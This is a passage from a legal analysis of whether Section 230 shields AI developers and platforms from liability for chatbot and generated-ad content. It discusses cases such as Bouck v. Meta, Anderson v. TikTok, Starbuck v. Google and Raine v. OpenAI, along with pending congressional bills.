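A developer such as OpenAI is in the position described above when people use its own chatbot. When it licenses the model to other businesses, it can argue that the customer wrote the instructions and chose the sources. That argument might help the developer if the customer told the model to make the unlawful statement, but it helps little with an ordinary hallucination, because the developer trained the model that produced it.

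A business that embeds another company's model, such as a travel agency with a chatbot on its website, could argue that the developer is "another information content provider" and that the business merely displays the developer's output. AOL kept its protection on similar facts in *Ben Ezra*, when a vendor supplied it with wrong stock quotations that it had not asked for. But AOL did not write instructions for composing the quotations, whereas the agency probably gave its chatbot a name, a tone and a task. The more the agency customizes the model, the weaker the comparison becomes. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted by Nover, says that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology, though the deployer may then have a claim against the developer. He was speaking of liability in general, and whether Section 230 protects the deployer remains open.

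A platform that only hosts outputs posted by users, as X did with the war videos, has by far the strongest case for Section 230 immunity. Its case doesn't depend on whether the user or an image generator such as Midjourney created a fake photograph, because either way the image came from someone else.

X is in a different position when its own chatbot, Grok, produces the material. As Villanueva points out, the same company runs the platform, the model and the interface that displays the answer, so X cannot easily attribute the answer to an outside developer. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) describes a starker example, in which Grok generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. A user may have supplied the photograph and the request, but the model made the sexual image, which is the unlawful element. X would have to argue that the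 request alone made the image the user's content.

Even summaries of user reviews raise the same issue. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), advice to platforms from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that such a summary may count as new content. A shopping site could therefore be protected from liability for a hundred reviews but not for a false sentence in its summary of them.

### Could the model be the "other" provider?

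Brown also raises the possibility that the chatbot itself counts as a separate information content provider. The company would then be publishing another provider's speech and would keep its Section 230 protection.

The statute's wording makes it difficult to treat the AI itself as the content provider, which must be a "person or entity" that is "responsible" for the information. "Entity" is a loose word, but a program that nobody can sue and that owns nothing is not responsible in any sense useful to a court. Miers also rejects the idea, but because she sees chatbots as tightly controlled systems that reflect their developers' intentions, not as autonomous actors. She may overstate that control, since developers cannot predict every answer, but a company can be responsible for a product whose behavior it cannot fully predict.

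The idea would also extend Section 230's protection too far. A newspaper could replace its reporters with a language model, publish whatever the model wrote and claim the protection it now has only for readers' comments.

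## What have courts and Congress done so far?

The clearest ruling so far on generative AI and the definition of "information content provider" is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, which concerns advertisements rather than a chatbot. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court for the Northern District of California issued the ruling on March 24, 2026.

### Bouck v. Meta: AI that writes advertisements

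The plaintiffs had lost money on shares of China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock. They first saw advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which well-known people seemed to recommend investment groups. One showed Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist with no apparent connection to the group, promoting daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups, where scammers posing as advisers urged them to buy the shares. According to a later ruling in the case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), the new demand raised the price from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days, while the scammers' partners used the groups to unload 240 million shares they had secretly acquired. The market learned of those shares on January 30, 2025, and the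 price fell to 15 cents. The plaintiffs say they lost more than $300 million.

Meta owns all three services, but Section 230 would normally protect it from liability for advertisements that scammers wrote. The plaintiffs therefore focused on three tools that Meta offers advertisers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) includes extracts in which Seeborg describes them. "Flexible Format" selects the images, layout and placement of an ad. "Dynamic Creative" recombines pictures, videos and text. "Advantage+ Creative" uses generative AI to write variations of the text, alter images and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group. The complaint alleged that the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 variations of the Subramanian ads.

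Meta argued that the tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg disagreed, mainly because Advantage+ Creative can add new text to ads. He cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist requested an ad asking whether people were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool used that line but also wrote others, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", followed by a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such lines without the scammers' "inspiration", but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta". Because the scammers had allegedly used the same tool, he found it plausible that Meta had written some of the false statements itself. He allowed the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud to continue.

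Seeborg also relied on *Forrest v. Meta Platforms*, a 2024 ruling by another judge of the same court. Scammers had impersonated the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest in ads for sham cryptocurrency investments. The judge refused to dismiss his suit because the two sides disagreed about how much Meta's tools determined the finished ads' appearance. Seeborg read *Forrest* as holding that improving an ad's appearance to attract more clicks was enough to lose Section 230's protection. He thought the case against Meta in *Bouck* was stronger because the tool had also generated text and images.

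His point about generated text is easier to defend than his reading of *Forrest*. A better layout may help a fraudulent ad succeed, but it doesn't make the ad fraudulent. Under *Roommates.com*, a website can edit and arrange users' material without becoming responsible for what was already unlawful in it. In *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) observes that the plaintiffs cleared this hurdle "relatively easily" and thinks the ruling should worry company boards.

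Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, question the ruling more directly. Like Miers in 2023, they argue that a generative tool should count as neutral. They also think Seeborg went further than he needed to by describing Meta as the creator of some of the ads' wording, when he could have said only that Meta contributed materially to the ads. In their view, that description could expose a platform to direct claims, such as false advertising, that don't require proof that the platform knew about the fraud. The concern is reasonable, although losing Section 230 protection doesn't establish any of the elements of those claims.

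The ruling is also weak on which false statement mattered. Seeborg's example in March was invented wording about investment returns, but in his June ruling he identified the important falsehood as the claim that celebrities were endorsing the groups. The scammers presumably chose the celebrities, even if Meta's tools produced dozens of versions of the ads. If the case had gone further, Meta could have argued that its AI added some sales talk but not the lie that drew people in. The plaintiffs would have needed evidence of what the tool contributed to the ads they saw, which the Reuters experiment couldn't provide.

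Seeborg dismissed the case on June 11, 2026, before anyone had to produce this evidence. He relied on the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars large class actions that use state law to sue over misstatements connected with buying or selling certain securities. Meta had used the plaintiffs' earlier success against them, arguing that if it had helped write the ads, they were suing over its own false statements about an investment, which the act covers. Seeborg agreed, but left the plaintiffs free to refile under federal securities law. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman doubts that they will, because such claims are much harder to plead. He also reports that another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits on the same ground on July 17. Those plaintiffs had alleged losses of nearly $30 million, according to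 Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

The June ruling did not withdraw what Seeborg had said about Section 230, and other plaintiffs can cite it. But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind any other court, or even other judges on the same court. This one also rested on allegations that Seeborg had to assume were true.

### Writing an ad and promoting one

On the same day as the March ruling in *Bouck*, Seeborg decided *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* in Meta's favor. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used to promote another Chinese stock. They argued that Meta had developed the ads by using its algorithms to show them to more people. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint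 with Leave to Amend* (2026). The scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent their endorsements, and Meta's targeting tools treated those ads like any others.

The results differed mostly because the two groups of plaintiffs made different allegations. In *Bouck*, the *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) referred to "advertisements created by Meta", while the *Suddeth* plaintiffs alleged that scammers had uploaded the material themselves. The schemes were very similar, so the scammers in *Suddeth* may also have used Meta's AI, but the plaintiffs didn't allege that they had.

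Seeborg let the advisers amend their complaint. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* that they dropped their claims about the ads and now say the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp chats. Meta asked Seeborg on May 21 to dismiss the amended complaint, and the motion was still pending in early August. Since people, not Meta's AI, allegedly wrote the WhatsApp messages, the motion is unlikely to produce another ruling on generated content like *Bouck*.

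In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same court held that Section 230 protected X from a user's lawsuit over his suspended accounts. X's use of AI in moderation did not change the result. This makes sense because deciding whether to carry a user's posts is a publisher's decision, whether an employee or a program makes it. The case offers little guidance on AI that generates content.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took a much narrower view of Section 230's protection for recommendations in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous "challenge" to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and therefore first-party content, even though a user had made the video. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had said weeks earlier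 that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts.

*Anderson* has more legal weight than *Bouck* because it binds the federal trial courts in those states, but its reasoning is open to doubt. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which letters to print, but the readers still wrote the letters, and Section 230 protects online services when they make that kind of choice. The Ninth Circuit treated recommendation algorithms as neutral tools in *WebGroup*. If the Third Circuit is right, an AI company's position is very weak there, since composing an answer is more expressive than selecting a video. Even if *Anderson* is wrong, the company would still have to show that someone else provided the chatbot's words.

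### What AI companies have argued

Companies that run chatbots have so far given judges few chances to decide who is the "information content provider" of a chatbot's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company didn't invoke Section 230 in its motion to dismiss and relied mainly on the First Amendment. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and let most of the claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

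Google also did not raise Section 230 in its motion to end Robby Starbuck's defamation suit in Delaware. Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and a claim that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements is true. It argued only that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people, or "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

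In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams denied Google's motion on July 24, 2026. To show publication, Starbuck relied partly on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he couldn't call its AI unreliable and also rely on that figure. Adams thought it possible that the number was right, which is all Delaware requires at this stage, though Google's objection is a fair point about the evidence. On actual malice, she noted that Starbuck had written to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. Google had accepted, only for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. Adams took no position on the wider questions about AI, so the ruling doesn't decide whether Google was the information content provider.

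Google may have left Section 230 out of its motion because its other arguments seemed stronger, or because it didn't want an early ruling against it on an issue that affects its whole business. Both explanations are speculation. Leaving the defense out of one motion doesn't necessarily mean Google has given it up.

OpenAI has taken a different approach in *Raine v. OpenAI*. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the family of teenager Adam Raine sued the company and its chief executive in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company also argued that Section 230 bars the family's claims. Raising a defense in an answer doesn't by itself require a judge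 to rule on it. Because the family is suing over ChatGPT's replies to Adam, OpenAI would have to explain how those replies came from another information content provider.

Lawsuits over Grok's sexual images could raise the issue more directly, since the generated image is itself the alleged wrong. In January 2026, the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, Grok's developer, over such images of her. Her claims include defective design, so a court could still decide the case on grounds other than who created the images.

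### Claims about design

Claims about a product's design can avoid the definition of "information content provider" because Section 230 applies only when a claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker. The leading example is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that showed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users allegedly believed that the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. Three young men died in a high-speed crash shortly after one of them opened the filter, and the parents of two of them sued Snap for negligent design. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the suit because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product did not depend on its role as a publisher, and the parents were not asking it to remove or edit anyone's message.

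A plaintiff suing a chatbot company can use the same approach. She might object to missing age checks or a program that never ends a conversation with a child in distress. The judge in *Garcia* allowed product liability claims based on alleged defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction is hard to maintain when the alleged defect is that the chatbot says dangerous things.

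Calling a feature a design defect doesn't always avoid Section 230. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the plaintiff was assaulted as a boy by men he met on a dating app, and he sued over the features that had matched them. As Seeborg explained in *Suddeth*, the Ninth Circuit found that those features merely helped users communicate and held that Section 230 barred most of the claims. A chatbot company could try the same argument, but the messages in *Grindr* plainly came from other users.

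A plaintiff can also sue over what the company itself says about its product. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT and that the chatbot aided mass shooters. OpenAI wrote its own marketing, so Section 230 should not protect a false statement in it. But courts look closely at such claims. The advisers in *Suddeth* also accused Meta of misleading people about safety, and Seeborg treated this as a claim that Meta should have warned them about other people's fraud, which Section 230 barred.

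### Why appeals may take years

An August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit makes it less likely that appeals courts will soon settle how the definition applies to AI. The case, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, combines thousands of lawsuits alleging that social media platforms are addictive and harm young people. The trial judge refused to dismiss many of the claims, and Meta appealed immediately. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that the Ninth Circuit had no power to hear the appeal yet.

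A party in a federal case can usually appeal only after the case is over, with a narrow exception for certain rulings that an appeals court could not effectively correct later. For example, if the law gives a defendant a right not to face trial at all, an appeal after the trial comes too late. Meta argued that Section 230 gives it such a right, and earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had called the protection "immunity from suit". Nguyen answered that the court had used the phrase loosely and had never decided the point. Section 230 is a defense to liability, so a company wrongly denied it can have the error corrected after the final judgment. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

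A company can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early under a separate statute. Meta had asked to appeal an earlier ruling in the same litigation this way, and the judge refused.

If a judge dismisses a whole case under Section 230, the plaintiff can appeal at once, but if the judge refuses, the company normally has to go through the exchange of evidence and perhaps a trial before it can appeal, and it may settle first, as Character.AI did in *Garcia*. Early rulings against AI companies could therefore accumulate for years in trial courts in the Ninth Circuit, where many of these companies are based, before the appeals court reviews one. Meta had no automatic right to appeal the March ruling in *Bouck*, and after winning in June it had little reason to.

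### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by changing the statute. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have added an exception for claims in which the underlying conduct involves a service's use or provision of generative AI, without changing the definition of "information content provider." Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

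Under the bill, Section 230 protection would have depended on whether the service used generative AI instead of on who provided the information. In most cases where an AI invents an accusation, the result would probably have been the same as under the existing definition. The difference would have been greatest where the AI adds nothing unlawful. A company whose chatbot quotes a defamatory blog post word for word has a good defense today, but under the bill it could have lost it just because a chatbot displayed the quotation. A platform that only hosts an AI image made elsewhere would probably have kept its protection because it did not use or provide the AI.

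In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a much broader bill, the Sunset Section 230 Act, which Congress has not passed. It would repeal the whole section two years after enactment. AI companies would then lose the defense, as would every forum and review site, and the definition of "information content provider" would no longer matter.

The 2023 bill is weak evidence that Section 230 already protects AI companies. The companies might argue that Congress would not need to remove a protection that did not exist, but legislators also propose bills to remove doubt about what a law already means, and bills can fail for reasons unrelated to the meaning of existing law. The Supreme Court has repeatedly warned against reading much into proposals that Congress did not enact, and a court deciding a chatbot case in 2026 still has to apply the existing definition from 1996.
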